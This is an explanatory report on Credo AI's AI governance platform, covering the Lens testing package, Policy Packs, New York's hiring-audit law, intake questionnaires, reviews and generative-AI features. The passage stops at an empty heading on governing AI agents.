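# Credo AI's Responsible AI Governance Platform and how it evolved

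## What is Credo AI's platform, and what did its first versions do?

Credo AI is a software company that sells an AI governance platform, which organisations use to record their AI systems, the requirements those systems must meet, and the evidence that they meet them. The systems themselves, which might screen job applicants or price insurance, are separate from the platform. AIwire's *Credo AI Announces Responsible AI Governance Platform* (2022), the announcement of the April 2022 release, lists product teams, data scientists and oversight staff as users, who use the platform to agree on the requirements for each AI system.

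Suppose a company wants software that reads job applications and picks candidates for interview. Credo AI calls that project a *use case*, meaning one or more AI models at work in a particular setting. Using the same model to decide which employees to train would be a separate use case, because the people affected and the applicable law would differ. A *Policy Pack* is a law, standard or company policy rewritten as a set of requirements that the use case must meet, and each requirement is a *control*. One control might require comparing how often the model selects men and women. Once someone supplies that comparison, it is *evidence*. Evidence can also be a document, a table or a selected answer. The platform uses the evidence to produce *governance artifacts*, which are the reports, disclosures and records that reviewers, customers, auditors or regulators read.

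### Why Singh founded the company

Navrina Singh, who had spent about twenty years in product work at Microsoft and Qualcomm, founded Credo AI in March 2020 with Eli Chen, an engineer from Netflix and Twitter. Her stated goal was to let organisations deliver "Responsible AI" at scale. In *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh, Founder and CEO, Credo AI*, Singh (2022) told a subcommittee of the House science committee that this meant AI that performs well and is also fair, transparent, safe, secure, protective of privacy and open to audit. She gave two examples of AI that fell short. A lender's system offered a wife a much lower credit line than her husband, although they shared an address and a joint income. A recruitment system trained mainly on men's CVs gave less weight to the word "Women's" in applications.

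Those cases are reasons to test AI systems, but Credo AI's argument for buying software to organise the testing is mostly about labour. *Credo AI Responsible AI Governance Platform*, an entry the company wrote for a public catalogue hosted by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes data scientists who resist governance because documentation takes time away from their models. It adds that each team tests and reports in its own way, so nobody can compare the risks of two projects and reviewers start from scratch with every new use case. This account is plausible, but Credo AI is selling the product, and the OECD does not vet the catalogue's entries.

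### From launch to transparency reports

Credo AI publicly launched its product on 20 October 2021. In its press release, which AIwire ran as *Credo AI Emerges from Stealth to Help Organizations Build Ethical AI* (2021), the company called the product "the world's first comprehensive governance platform for Artificial Intelligence". A report in the trade magazine DBTA, *Credo AI Emerges from Stealth with Platform Promise of Building Ethical AI*, left out "world's first" and attributed the promised benefits to "the vendor". By then Credo AI had raised $5.5 million. It said it already had several Fortune 500 customers but did not name them.

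According to the company, the 2021 product had tools for assessing and auditing models and a central store for governance artifacts. It also kept a running record of models, policies, processes and the people responsible for them. The record covered the decisions behind an AI system from creation through testing, deployment and monitoring, and customers could share it with outsiders. This is still the basic idea of the platform. The launch material gives little detail on where the requirements came from or how a test result became a finding about compliance.

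The April 2022 release added ready-made "policy guardrails" that teams could choose to suit a use case. The platform compared the use case with these guardrails and listed the gaps. It also took test results from Lens, the company's open-source testing package, and turned them into risk scores for areas such as fairness, performance, privacy and security. Customers could adjust how much human review a use case received according to its risk. The platform produced "cards" (short standard descriptions of a model or use case), audit trails of who decided what, and risk and compliance reports that people had formally attested to. A separate portal let customers assess AI products they had bought from vendors.

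Singh (2022), in *Credo AI Announces the World's First Responsible AI Governance Platform*, again claimed a first, this time with the adjective "context-driven" instead of "comprehensive". Such a claim means less when the company also names the category. Credo AI did not explain in either April announcement how it calculated a risk score from a measurement, so readers could not tell how a given fairness result would affect the score, or why.

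By September, when Singh testified, "Policy Pack" had become the standard name for the sets of requirements. She said that a Policy Pack supplies the technical and procedural requirements for a use case, and Lens tests the model and its data against the technical ones. The platform then generates model cards, assessment reports, transparency reports or audit reports.

Singh spent much of her testimony explaining why the requirements have to vary with the use case, using two kinds of fairness test as examples. *Parity of outcomes* checks whether a model gives a benefit to different groups at the same rate, which matters when the benefit is a loan. *Parity of performance* checks whether the model is equally accurate for different groups. This is the right test for a system that looks for tumours in scans, which should not find breast cancer equally often in men and women. A platform with one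 built-in fairness test would therefore give the wrong answer for many of its use cases. Singh concluded that someone has to choose the measure for each setting, and said that her company's data scientists worked with customers on the choice.

She also told the subcommittee that many companies kept their test results to themselves because, without benchmarks, they could not tell whether a number was good or bad. She wanted lawmakers to require disclosure so that benchmarks could emerge from the published results. The argument has some merit, but Credo AI also stood to gain, since companies required to report would have a reason to buy reporting software.

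Five weeks later, on 3 November 2022, the company released that software in an update centred on transparency reports and disclosures (Shattuck 2022, *Credo AI Product Update*). Policy Packs now included templates for the reporting requirements of a law or internal policy, with instructions on what evidence technical teams had to produce. The platform filled in reports from the technical data, using different templates for colleagues, customers and regulators. Reviewers could then approve a report and attest that it was accurate, and the platform logged their approval for internal auditors. According to Shattuck, a simple compliance report had previously taken some customers' data scientists weeks or even months, but she gave no figure for how long one took after the update.

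### How Lens tested a model

Credo AI Lens is an open-source Python package, so anyone can inspect the code to see how it calculates a result. Eisenberg (2023) explained in *Credo AI DS head on operationalizing responsible AI* that plenty of free tools for testing models already existed, but developers had trouble finding them and fitting them into their work, and only specialists could read the results. Lens took most of its tests from such tools, added some of the company's own, and put a common wrapper around them so that a data scientist could run them all in the same way.

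Puletti (2023), in *Credo AI Lens™*, showed the procedure on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. The data scientist has already trained the model and set aside some data for testing. She first wraps the model and the test data in Lens's own formats, and marks which column holds a *sensitive feature* such as sex or race. She then creates a Lens session containing both, and adds "evaluators", each of which is a bundle of related tests. In Puletti's example they measure three things:

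- *precision*: of the borrowers the model flags as likely to default, the share who do default;
- *recall*: of the borrowers who default, the share the model flags;
- *equal opportunity*: whether recall is the same for each group.

A final command runs the tests. Eisenberg pointed out that Lens keeps the model and data in the user's own system by default, so nothing has to leave the company up to this point.

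An additional package, credoai-connect, links Lens to the governance platform. With it, the data scientist can name a Policy Pack instead of choosing tests by hand, and Lens runs the assessments specified in the pack. Another command exports the results to the platform, where they count as evidence and are used in reports. A Policy Pack is therefore more than a checklist, because for technical requirements it contains instructions that a program can carry out.

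In January 2023 Lens officially supported five kinds of assessment. *Equity* compared outcomes across groups. *Fairness* compared the model's performance across groups and looked for proxies, which are seemingly neutral data that reveal a sensitive feature (a postcode can reveal a lot about race). *Performance* covered accuracy and similar measures, overall and by group. *Explainability* used a common method called SHAP to estimate how much each input contributed to the model's predictions. *Data profiling* produced descriptive statistics about a dataset. Lens also had experimental features. Security and privacy were not among the five official assessments, although Credo AI had advertised Lens in April 2022 as covering security, and Puletti wrote in the same article that the platform's integrations with Lens made security and privacy easy to assess.

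Credo AI no longer maintains Lens. The last version, 1.1.8, dates from 3 May 2023, according to RepositoryStats' *credo-ai / credoai_lens*. The owner archived the code on 18 December 2023, making it read-only, according to the notice on Credo AI's *Releases* page. In January 2025, only 46 users of the code-hosting site GitHub had starred it. The company has since published another Python package, which PyPI's *recent updates for pycredoai* lists with releases in January and March 2026. The listing describes it only as a "Credo AI SDK" (a kit for developers to connect their own programs), which isn't enough to show that it is a successor to Lens.

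### From a hiring model to a bias report

Credo AI built one of its first Policy Packs for New York City's law on automated hiring, *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021). The law bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. In comments to the city in June 2022, Credo AI (2022) objected that the law did not properly define a bias audit or specify what the published summary must contain. Such gaps are a serious difficulty for the maker of a Policy Pack, because a requirement must be defined before anyone can write a test for it.

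The city supplied the missing definitions in April 2023, in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the rate of the most selected group. The result is the *impact ratio*. The following figures are invented for illustration, in the layout of the city's own examples:

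| Sex | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 42 | 42% | 0.70 |

The women's ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70, so the model selects women at 70% of the rate at which it selects men. In Singh's terms, this measures only parity of outcomes. Suppose only 60 of the men and 42 of the women were qualified, and the model selected exactly those people. The impact ratio would still be 0.70, but an equal-opportunity test would show no gap because the model selected every qualified man and woman.

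Credo AI's *Request a Demo of NYC Local Law No. 144 Policy Pack* describes the Policy Pack as a set of modular requirements specific to the law, against which the software assesses models, datasets and use cases. If the pack's controls follow the city's final rule, the calculation in the table above satisfies only one of them. Others would require the same calculation by race and ethnicity, and for each combination of sex with race or ethnicity. The ratios can differ greatly between these groupings. In one of the city's example audits, of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", women as a whole have a ratio of 0.82 and Asian women a ratio of 0.33, although the sample includes only twelve Asian women.

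Further controls would require evidence of where the data came from and how many applicants the calculation left out because their sex or race was unknown. Puletti's demonstration of Lens used data set aside for testing, but the city wants records of the tool's use on real candidates, and accepts test data only where there are too few such records for a statistically significant audit. The platform can place the collected evidence in a report template, and reviewers can check and approve the report. The public summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, the number whose category is unknown, the selection rates, the impact ratios, and the date the employer began using the tool.

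The law does not set a pass mark for the audit. The city's official guidance, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that employers need not take any specific action because of an audit's results. An employer could publish the ratio of 0.70 and keep using the model without breaching Local Law 144. Federal, state and city laws against discrimination would still apply, and the employer might be breaching those.

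People usually treat 0.80 as the pass mark, a figure that comes from federal guidelines. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The illustrative model would need to select 48 women to reach that threshold. In 2026 the Justice Department advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for discrimination at work, that the Commission's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The National Law Review reported, before any such rule had appeared, that the Commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing its guidance on selection procedures, to take effect in January 2027. New York's formula is set in the city's own rule and does not depend on the federal one.

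If a compliance report marks 0.70 as a failure, the threshold comes from the customer, Credo AI or the federal guidelines, and readers should know which. In its 2022 comments, Credo AI warned that an audit reduced to a four-fifths check would "add no value" for the people affected, and argued that neither the vendor nor the employer should write the audit's rules.

The platform's report also does not meet the law's audit requirement by itself, because the audit must come from an independent auditor. That auditor cannot have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. A hiring company that runs the tests on its own model has only prepared material for the auditor. Companies have so far faced little pressure to get the independent audit. New York's State Comptroller found in December 2025 that the city's enforcement of the law was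 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

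## How does an AI system move from registration to approval?

New York's hiring law covers one kind of software, but a large organisation may have many other AI projects. Before testing them, the organisation has to identify them and decide which requirements apply to each. Credo AI added most of its tools for this between July 2023 and mid-2025.

The public documentation of these tools is old, so customers may now see different screens and options from those it describes. The newest release note, in Credo AI's *Release Notes* (2025), covers version 19.1.2 and dates from 19 August 2025. Credo AI has since published instructions for programmers connecting other software to the platform. It also lists "approval gates" and "audit trails" on a product page from April 2026, without explaining how they work.

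Suppose an online retailer in Germany wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their orders. The chatbot uses a large language model to generate text, and it can look up a customer's name, address and past purchases.

### Registering the chatbot

The AI Registry is the platform's inventory of use cases. When Credo AI made it generally available in July 2023, the company presented it as an easy place to start, since an organisation cannot govern systems it does not know about. The registry also suggested likely risks for each use case and let managers weigh a project's risk against its expected revenue.

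The retailer's product manager registers the chatbot by clicking "New AI Use Case" and giving it a name, which makes her what Credo AI's glossary calls its *owner*. She can bring in contributors to answer particular questions. Administrators, typically the retailer's AI governance team, can see and change every use case, and they write the rules the platform applies.

She then fills in four descriptive fields, which the platform uses to recommend risks and Policy Packs:

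| Field | Entry for the chatbot | What the platform recommends from it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | External chatbot | Risks and Policy Packs |
| Region | European Union | Policy Packs |
| Industry | Retail | Policy Packs |
| AI type | Generative AI | Risks and Policy Packs |

Administrators can hide any of these fields, but Credo AI warns that the recommendations based on a hidden field then stop.

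### From answers to requirements

The intake questionnaire covers how, where and why the organisation will use the system. Administrators can write their own questionnaire or adapt one of Credo AI's. According to Credo AI's *Questionnaire Documentation*, answers can be free text, a single choice, several choices or an uploaded file.

Some answers set off automatic steps. A *trigger* is an answer that an administrator has picked out in advance, and an *action* is what the platform does when someone gives that answer. Credo AI illustrates this with a question about whether the use case takes in or produces personally identifiable information. The retailer's product manager answers "Yes", because the chatbot reads names and addresses. Under Credo AI's example rule, the platform then does four things:

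- it attaches a privacy alert for reviewers to see;
- it makes the privacy team a required reviewer;
- it adds the risk that the use case "may leak sensitive data";
- it adds a control requiring a data privacy review.

Other actions can reveal further questions, fill in a descriptive field, apply a Policy Pack or set the *risk category*. The risk category is a label for the whole use case, such as High, Medium or Low. (Credo AI (2025) renamed it "Risk Classification" in January 2025.)

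In June 2024, Credo AI (2024) extended triggers to combinations of answers. Its example was a company that counts every customer-facing application of a language model as high-risk. The chatbot is customer-facing and uses a language model, so the platform sets its category to High. Since December 2024, the highest triggered level has prevailed, according to Credo AI's *Release Notes* (2024) for that month, so the category stays High even if another answer triggers Low.

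The retailer's administrators decided in advance how to treat all chatbots of this kind, and the software applied their decision. Nobody has assessed this chatbot itself yet. "High" is also the retailer's own label. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has separate criteria for deciding whether a chatbot is "high-risk".

The rules work only if people answer correctly. If the product manager forgets that the chatbot reads customers' orders and answers "No" on personal data, none of the four privacy steps is triggered. Mentioning the addresses in a free-text answer wouldn't trigger them either, because free text can only set off an alert or fill in a field. A reviewer who reads the description might still notice the mistake. Since May 2026, customers have also been able to have an assistant draft the answers for people to check (Aldana and Stewart, 2026, *Announcing General Availability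 of Govern AI Assistant (GAIA)*).

Triggers were the main new feature in Credo AI's release of 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament approved the EU AI Act. The release, described in Credo AI's *March 2024* (2024), also added governance plans and a questionnaire for working out which use cases the Act covers. A day later, Credo AI (2024) marketed the new features as "Governance, Risk, and Compliance for AI", or "GRC for AI". GRC is an established name for managing a company's risks and legal duties. Stewart and Shattuck (2024), in *Introducing Governance, Risk and Compliance (GRC) for AI*, called Credo AI's platform the "first and only" one of its kind for enterprises, the company's third such claim in three years. The practical change was smaller but useful. Since January, an answer had been able to alert reviewers, and now it could also determine who the reviewers were and add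 requirements. The March release also included Policy Packs for the EU AI Act, which Credo AI replaced in December 2024 with versions based on the law's final text.

### When answers or rules change

Suppose the retailer decides that the chatbot will answer only general questions about delivery, and the product manager changes her answer on personal data to "No". The platform removes the privacy team from the list of reviewers, unless the team has already left a review. It also removes the data-leak risk and its control, unless someone has started work on them. These exceptions protect work in progress but can leave requirements in place that no longer apply. Credo AI added these removals in stages, starting with Policy Packs and controls in June 2024, followed by risks and reviewers in November (Credo AI, 2024) and risk categories in December.

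Credo AI warns in its documentation that changing triggers on a questionnaire already in use "can sometimes result in instability". It advises administrators to create a new questionnaire with the new triggers and apply it to the existing use cases. The company planned to address the problem in the last quarter of 2024.

Credo AI fixed at least some of these problems. In November 2024 it repaired a fault that made answers disappear when a use case moved to a new version of its questionnaire. In December it ensured that hidden questions would appear after such an update and that deleting a trigger would undo its actions.

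Credo AI made more repairs in 2025. Its *Release Notes* (2025) for 3 April report a fix for a "critical bug" in which updating one questionnaire deactivated the evidence attached to others in the same use case. Later that year, version 18.0 fixed a fault that stopped a use case's other triggers from working after someone manually removed an automatically added Policy Pack (Credo AI's *Release Notes* for that version). The warning about instability was still in the documentation in September 2025, so either part of the problem remained or Credo AI had not updated the page.

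Faults of this kind are easy to miss, because if the privacy team is never added to the chatbot's reviewers, the list looks just like that of a chatbot that uses no personal data. Credo AI's *Release Notes* (2024) for 30 October report that triggers had failed to fire when administrators uploaded many use cases at once. Until March 2025, the platform sometimes left out reviewers whom a trigger should have added, according to Credo AI's *Release Notes* (2025) for version 16.0. Credo AI's *Release Notes* (2025) for 9 April describe another fault, which made actions "fail silently" when they should have filled in certain fields. Customers who rely on triggers would do well to test them on dummy use cases, especially after an update.

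### The governance plan and its risk scores

The *governance plan* lists what the chatbot's team must do. Its *risk plan* contains the risks to reduce and the controls for reducing them, and its *compliance plan* contains the Policy Packs that apply. According to Credo AI's *Governance Plan Documentation*, the platform fills in the governance plan as the governance team works on these two parts, and every relevant control should have an owner and a due date.

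The personal-data trigger has already added one risk and one control to the chatbot's plan. The governance team can add more from Credo AI's library, which the company rebuilt in April 2025 because the old one was too large and full of duplicates. The new library has 50 risks under 15 headings, and 42 controls. Credo AI says at least one control addresses each risk. For the chatbot, the team might add the risk of "dangerous or violent content".

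Since April 2024, users have been able to score each risk before controls (*inherent risk*) and after controls are in place (*residual risk*), as Credo AI's *April 2024* (2024) describes. Each score consists of a likelihood and an impact. The platform shows the scores on two heat maps, which are coloured grids with the most serious risks in one corner. The retailer's team might judge that a leak of customer data is likely and would do serious harm. If the team then stops the chatbot from reading home addresses, it might lower both the likelihood and the impact, and the risk would move away from that corner on the residual map.

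People enter these scores, and Credo AI's release note gives no formula for combining likelihood with impact or for calculating how much a control reduces either. A residual score is therefore somebody's judgement, and two teams could score the same chatbot differently. This is a change from the 2022 platform, which turned test results from Lens into risk scores. The chatbot's risk category instead reflects where, how and why the retailer uses the chatbot, so it can remain High even if the team rates every residual risk as low.

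### Building a Policy Pack

The compliance plan might include Credo AI's Policy Pack for the EU AI Act. The retailer can also turn its own chatbot policy into a pack. According to Credo AI's *Policy Pack Builder Tutorial*, an administrator names and describes the pack and enters the domains, industries and regions it is for, to help the platform recommend it for the right use cases. She then adds the controls and publishes it. She can also copy an existing pack and edit it.

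Each control applies either to the use case or to its models. A use-case control needs one set of evidence, and a model control needs a set for every model in the use case. Suppose the chatbot has two models, one that writes the answers and one that works out which language the customer is using. The retailer's pack might look like this:

| Control | Applies to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customers know they are talking to software | Use case | Uploaded file: a screenshot of the opening message |
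| Staff can take over a conversation | Use case | Yes or No |
| The model's known weaknesses are on record | Each model | Text |
| The model rarely makes mistakes on test questions | Each model | Metric: error rate, with an upper threshold of 5% |

The team has to supply the text and the error rate for each of the two models. A control can also require a data table, a statistical test or a choice from a list.

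These kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength. A team can answer the question about staff with one click, but it has to run a test to get the error rate. Even the error rate means little unless the reviewer knows which questions were in the test, so a careful administrator would ask for those too.

In 2025 Credo AI added two kinds of limits for metrics, described in its *Release Notes* for version 18.2. *Mathematical bounds* set the range of possible values. If the retailer sets them at 0 and 100% and a connected program sends an error rate of 140%, the platform rejects it. *Governance bounds* divide the possible values into named, coloured bands, such as "good" up to 5% and "poor" above that. If the chatbot's error rate were 40%, the platform would accept the value and show it as "poor", but a person would still have to decide what to do about it.

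### What a review decides

After the product manager answers the questionnaire, she submits the chatbot for review. Credo AI introduced reviews on 8 January 2024, two months before it introduced triggers. Since December 2024, ordinary users have been unable to add reviewers to their own use cases manually, which makes it harder for a project team to choose lenient reviewers.

Reviewers see the alerts, the risk category and the governance plan. They give their opinions, and then someone makes the final decision. Credo AI's *Reviews Documentation* lists these options:

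| Who chooses | Option | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer | Sign-off | The use case can go ahead with the governance plan |
| Each reviewer | Request Changes | The reviewer wants changes before the review ends |
| Each reviewer | Reject | The reviewer votes against the use case, on the record |
| Final decision | Approve the Review | The use case can go ahead with no changes to the plan, mainly for low-risk cases |
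| Final decision | Approve with Plan | The use case can go ahead if the team follows the governance plan (the most common outcome) |
| Final decision | Cancel Review | The use case cannot go ahead for now |

Credo AI apparently never finished this page, which still contains an instruction to insert a diagram "with a red x on it". By October 2024 the buttons for the final decision had different names, "Move to Governance" and "Keep in Intake".

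A single reviewer cannot block approval. According to Credo AI's *January 2024* (2024), administrators can override a review and approve or close it at any time. If the privacy team asks for changes to the chatbot and an administrator approves it anyway, the platform keeps the open requests on record. A review can also end before everyone has responded. Since March 2025 the platform has shown how many reviewers have yet to approve, but the person closing the review can still close it. Making the privacy team a "required" reviewer therefore ensures that the platform requests its review, but the retailer needs its own rule about whether anyone may proceed without it.

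### From an approved plan to a cleared chatbot

The likely outcome for the chatbot is "Approve with Plan". The reviewers have agreed on what the team must prove, but most of the proof is still missing. The chatbot then moves from *Intake*, where people work out the requirements, to *Governance*, where the team supplies the evidence. When Credo AI introduced the two stages in March 2024, only administrators could make this move. Credo AI's *Governance Status Documentation* advises against moving a use case back and recommends a new review if the plan has to change.

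In the second quarter of 2025 Credo AI let customers add stages of their own, such as a pilot or a development stage. Credo AI's *Governance Workflow Stages Enhancements (Q2, 2025)* (2025) sets out five steps within a stage:

1. **Assessing**: the product manager answers or updates the questionnaire.
2. **Reviewing Assessment**: a reviewer or administrator checks her answers.
3. **Collecting Evidence**: the team supplies evidence for each control. The reviewer can also add or remove risks and Policy Packs, for example by adding the EU AI Act pack after seeing that the chatbot will serve people in the EU.
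4. **Reviewing Evidence**: a reviewer or administrator checks the evidence.
5. **Cleared**: the use case can move to the next stage.

By default, Intake has no evidence steps and Governance has all five. Administrators can switch steps off, so "Cleared" means different things at different companies. If the retailer adds a development stage without evidence steps, the chatbot can clear that stage with the questionnaire alone. The final review before launch happens in the Governance stage, which then continues for as long as the chatbot is in use.

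Each control also has its own status. Until 2025 a control was either "Incomplete" or "Complete". Version 18.2 renamed these "In Progress" and "Completed", and added "Ready for Validation" for controls that have evidence nobody has checked yet. When the team enters an error rate of 3% for the model that writes the answers, the corresponding control becomes "Ready for Validation", and a reviewer decides whether to mark it "Completed". The reviewer can mark a control "Cancelled" if it no longer applies.

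### Reports and the audit trail

The platform can turn the chatbot's records into several reports. A *risk report* lists the risks and what the team has done about them. A *compliance report* shows how far the chatbot meets the laws and policies in its plan, and separate reports cover individual Policy Packs. Users can download the risk and compliance reports as PDF files.

According to Credo AI's *Create Artifacts for Audit*, the platform automatically adds every governance decision to the audit trail. For the chatbot, an auditor should be able to see who answered the question on personal data, who approved the plan and whether anyone changed the answers afterwards. The reasons for a decision may be harder to find, because reviewers can decide without leaving a comment.

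In April 2025, Credo AI restored audit logs that had been missing from the compliance screen. *Credo AI SDK 1.2* (Tripathi, 2026) announced a way for customers' own programs to retrieve the audit trail. Before August 2026, according to the announcement, customers who wanted a clean copy had to ask someone for an export.

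## How has the product changed for generative AI and AI agents?

Credo AI built its first product for models that produce a score or a decision, such as a prediction that a borrower will default. Generative AI produces text, code or images, and many companies buy it instead of training it themselves. AI agents carry out tasks with software tools, so they can change files or send messages without anyone checking each step. Since 2023 Credo AI has added features for both generative AI and agents, some much closer to finished than others.

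Credo AI's *Measurable Trust for Every AI System*, a product page from April 2026, divides the company's history into three eras: machine-learning models from 2020 to 2023, generative AI in 2024 and 2025, and agents from 2026. Although the page is meant to show that Credo AI was always ahead, it dates two of the company's products too late. GenAI Guardrails, the company's first big release for generative AI, came out in May 2023. The Agent Registry, which the page places in the agent era, entered public preview in September 2025.

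*Introducing Credo AI Agent Governor* (Aldana, 2026) gave a more useful account, without dates, in which companies first governed models, then the outputs of generative AI, and now govern the actions of agents. People can check an output before relying on it, but an agent may take hundreds of actions in one session, too many for anyone to review each one beforehand.

The table gives the latest release stage Credo AI announced for each feature. In a preview, customers try a feature before it becomes a standard product. General availability means any customer can get it.

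| Feature | Date | Release stage |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI Guardrails | May 2023 | General availability |
| Generative-AI risk and controls library | June 2024 | Part of the platform until a smaller library replaced it in April 2025 |
| Vendor Registry | September 2024 | Launch, with no stage stated |
| Integrations Hub | October 2024 | General availability |
| Microsoft integration | May 2025 | Beta |
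| Enlarged Model Registry | 2025 | Part of version 19.0 |
| Agent Registry | September 2025 | Public preview |
| Shadow AI Discovery | November 2025 | Private preview |
| Software development kit (SDK) | January 2026 | Launch; version 1.2 in August 2026 |
| Insights Hub | March 2026 | Free public website |
| GAIA | February 2026 | General availability since May 2026 |
| Agent Governor | July 2026 | Research preview |
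| Support for the AIUC-1 standard | September 2026 | Announcement, with no stage stated |

### Did the guardrails block anything?

By early 2023, employees were trying out ChatGPT and similar tools, and their employers worried about leaks of confidential data, insecure code and copied material. According to Credo AI, many companies had decided to "wait, review and test" and wanted "a control layer at the point of use".

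*Introducing GenAI Guardrails* (Shattuck, 2023) mostly described features that set requirements or displayed information, rather than software that stops things. A registry listed generative AI projects, with suggested risks for each. Policy Packs covered tools that generate text, code or images, and dashboards showed how employees used those tools.

Two other parts of the platform came closer to blocking. Governance staff could use its connections to other software to configure filters that check what users type and what the model returns. Such filters block text, but Shattuck presented them as part of the connected tools, which she did not name. Credo AI also offered a "sandbox" that wrapped around a language model so that employees could experiment safely, but she did not explain what it prevented. The guardrails were therefore mainly policies and requirements, with a central place to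 configure blocking done by other software.

### A bigger library, then a smaller one

A governance team needs to know what can go wrong with generative AI before it can write requirements for it. In June 2024, Credo AI announced more than 400 new controls for generative AI (Shattuck and Stewart, 2024, *Announcing the World's Largest GenAI Risk and Controls Library*). The controls drew on a draft that NIST, the US standards agency, had published in April. The library now held nearly 700 risk scenarios and controls, and the platform recommended suitable ones for each use case. Shattuck and Stewart argued that having more controls would make these recommendations faster and more accurate. But the library turned out to be too large, and the April 2025 rebuild cut it to fewer than 100 entries.

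The free AI Governance Insights Hub offers similar material to anyone. When it opened in March 2026, it contained more than 100 regulations, 80 risk scenarios and more than 100 controls (Eisenberg and Sanders, 2026, *AI Governance Intelligence, Unified and Free*). It is mainly useful because it links them. A visitor can start from a regulation, see which risks it addresses, and then find the controls that reduce each risk. Visitors can also fill in a guided form about the type of system, industry and jurisdiction to get a ranked list of risks with suggested controls.

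Visitors to the Hub can vote on whether a control works and how hard it is to put in place. The votes may help a team choose between two controls, but voters do not need to have tested either one. Credo AI calls the Hub a "reference layer" that does not replace a company's own governance programme.

### Approving vendors and models

In September 2024, Credo AI launched the Vendor Registry, which stores information about AI suppliers in one place. If the German retailer uses an OpenAI model for its chatbot and later wants the same model to write product descriptions, its governance team can reuse the information about OpenAI instead of collecting it again. The registry came with data on eleven suppliers, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Salesforce, and the company promoted it as a way to "greenlight entire AI vendors".

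That slogan is hard to reconcile with Credo AI's reasons for governing use cases. Three months earlier, Shattuck and Stewart gave the example of an insurance company's chatbot, whose risks depend on the policy, the claim and the customer. The retailer can reuse what it knows about OpenAI's security, but it still has to decide whether this particular chatbot should read home addresses.

In 2025, version 19.0 of Credo AI's platform added a separate process for models, with intake questionnaires, a status showing whether the customer had approved or rejected each model, and links between models and their vendors. If a vendor has a security problem, a customer can now look up which of its models come from that vendor. Customers could also request ready-made records for popular models of the time, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1.

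### Evidence from other software

The Integrations Hub addresses developers' complaint about having to copy information into the platform from the tools they work in. It connects Credo AI to project management software, such as Jira, and to software for building models, such as Amazon SageMaker. VentureBeat reported that the platform can then collect the relevant data from those tools without anyone uploading a document. Singh gave the example of New York's hiring law, for which the platform would fetch the "demographic parity ratio", the lowest of the groups' impact ratios (0.70 for the illustrative hiring model).

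The connections listed in the October 2024 press release may not all have worked at the time. Credo AI wrote that they "will be available", and in 2025 it was still preparing a ServiceNow integration for that company's app store.

The best-documented connection is to Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications. *Credo AI Collaborates with Microsoft to Accelerate Trustworthy AI* (Singh and Panigrahy, 2025) announced the connection as a beta, six months after the two companies unveiled it. The connection adds 19 controls to Credo AI's platform, each tied to one of Microsoft's tests. Some tests check for violent or hateful text, some check whether the model can be tricked into breaking its rules, and others measure the quality of its answers.

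If the retailer built its chatbot on Azure, it might need the control for *groundedness*, which tests whether answers stick to the source material. According to Credo AI's documentation, the control includes Python code. A developer copies it, fills in the account details and supplies a file of the chatbot's answers. The code runs the test and sends the result to Microsoft's evaluation page and to Credo AI, where it becomes evidence. This works much like Lens, but uses Microsoft's tests instead of Credo AI's.

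In *How Azure AI Foundry and Partners Simplify Governance Without Slowing Developers Down*, Microsoft's Sameki (2025) explained that compliance staff see the chatbot's results and decide whether to approve the deployment, require changes to the model or start another review. A bad result does not by itself keep the chatbot offline.

Customers can write their own connections to other systems with the SDK, the Python package that appeared on PyPI in January 2026. The SDK manages records and does not test models, so it does not replace Lens. In *Introducing the Credo AI SDK*, Kadapatti (2026) gave the example of a program that registers a use case whenever someone files an AI-related request in Jira. Version 1.2 let such programs submit evidence, answer questionnaires, fill in custom fields and generate reports. The Microsoft integration was designed from the start to send in test results, so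 Tripathi's statement that before version 1.2 evidence "could be reviewed, not written back" can't have been true of every connection.

### How GAIA drafts an intake record

GAIA, short for Govern AI Assistant, is for governance teams with more requests than they can handle. Aldana (2026), in *Governance at the Speed of AI*, described a team that could approve 6 use cases in the time it received 100 requests. Applied to the retailer's chatbot, the process would look like this:

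1. The product manager types a description of the chatbot or uploads a document, such as the project plan.
2. GAIA suggests a description, a domain and other details for the registry.
3. GAIA drafts an answer to each question in the intake questionnaire, with its reasons.
4. The product manager approves, edits or rejects each suggestion.
5. GAIA recommends risks from the library, and controls for each risk.
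6. The governance team settles the plan, and reviewers decide on the use case in the usual way.

A person therefore has to confirm the drafted answers and later approve the use case. Credo AI's *Governance at the Speed of AI Innovation*, the product page for GAIA, says each drafted answer has a confidence level and a source citation, which should make checking easier. The company does not say whether the software stops users from accepting every answer without reading it.

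Checking GAIA's draft answers matters because a wrong one can keep the privacy team out of the review. For example, if the project plan doesn't mention that the chatbot looks up customers' orders, GAIA might draft "No" to the question about personal data.

Some of GAIA's features predate its name. In February 2024, *Introducing Credo AI Assist* (Aldana and Eisenberg, 2024) announced optional features that drafted a use case's description from a document and recommended risks and controls. GAIA's main addition is drafting questionnaire answers. Early on, in a brief for trial customers, Credo AI (2025) also promised an "AI Review Assistant" that would point out gaps and contradictions to reviewers. The announcements of the preview and the general release do not mention it, although it would have been a useful check on GAIA's own drafts.

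Credo AI also wants to let customers' own agents work on the platform. In May 2026, Aldana and Stewart promised a preview, within the quarter, of a connection that would let those agents read records, submit assessments and start reviews.

### Recording agents and watching them

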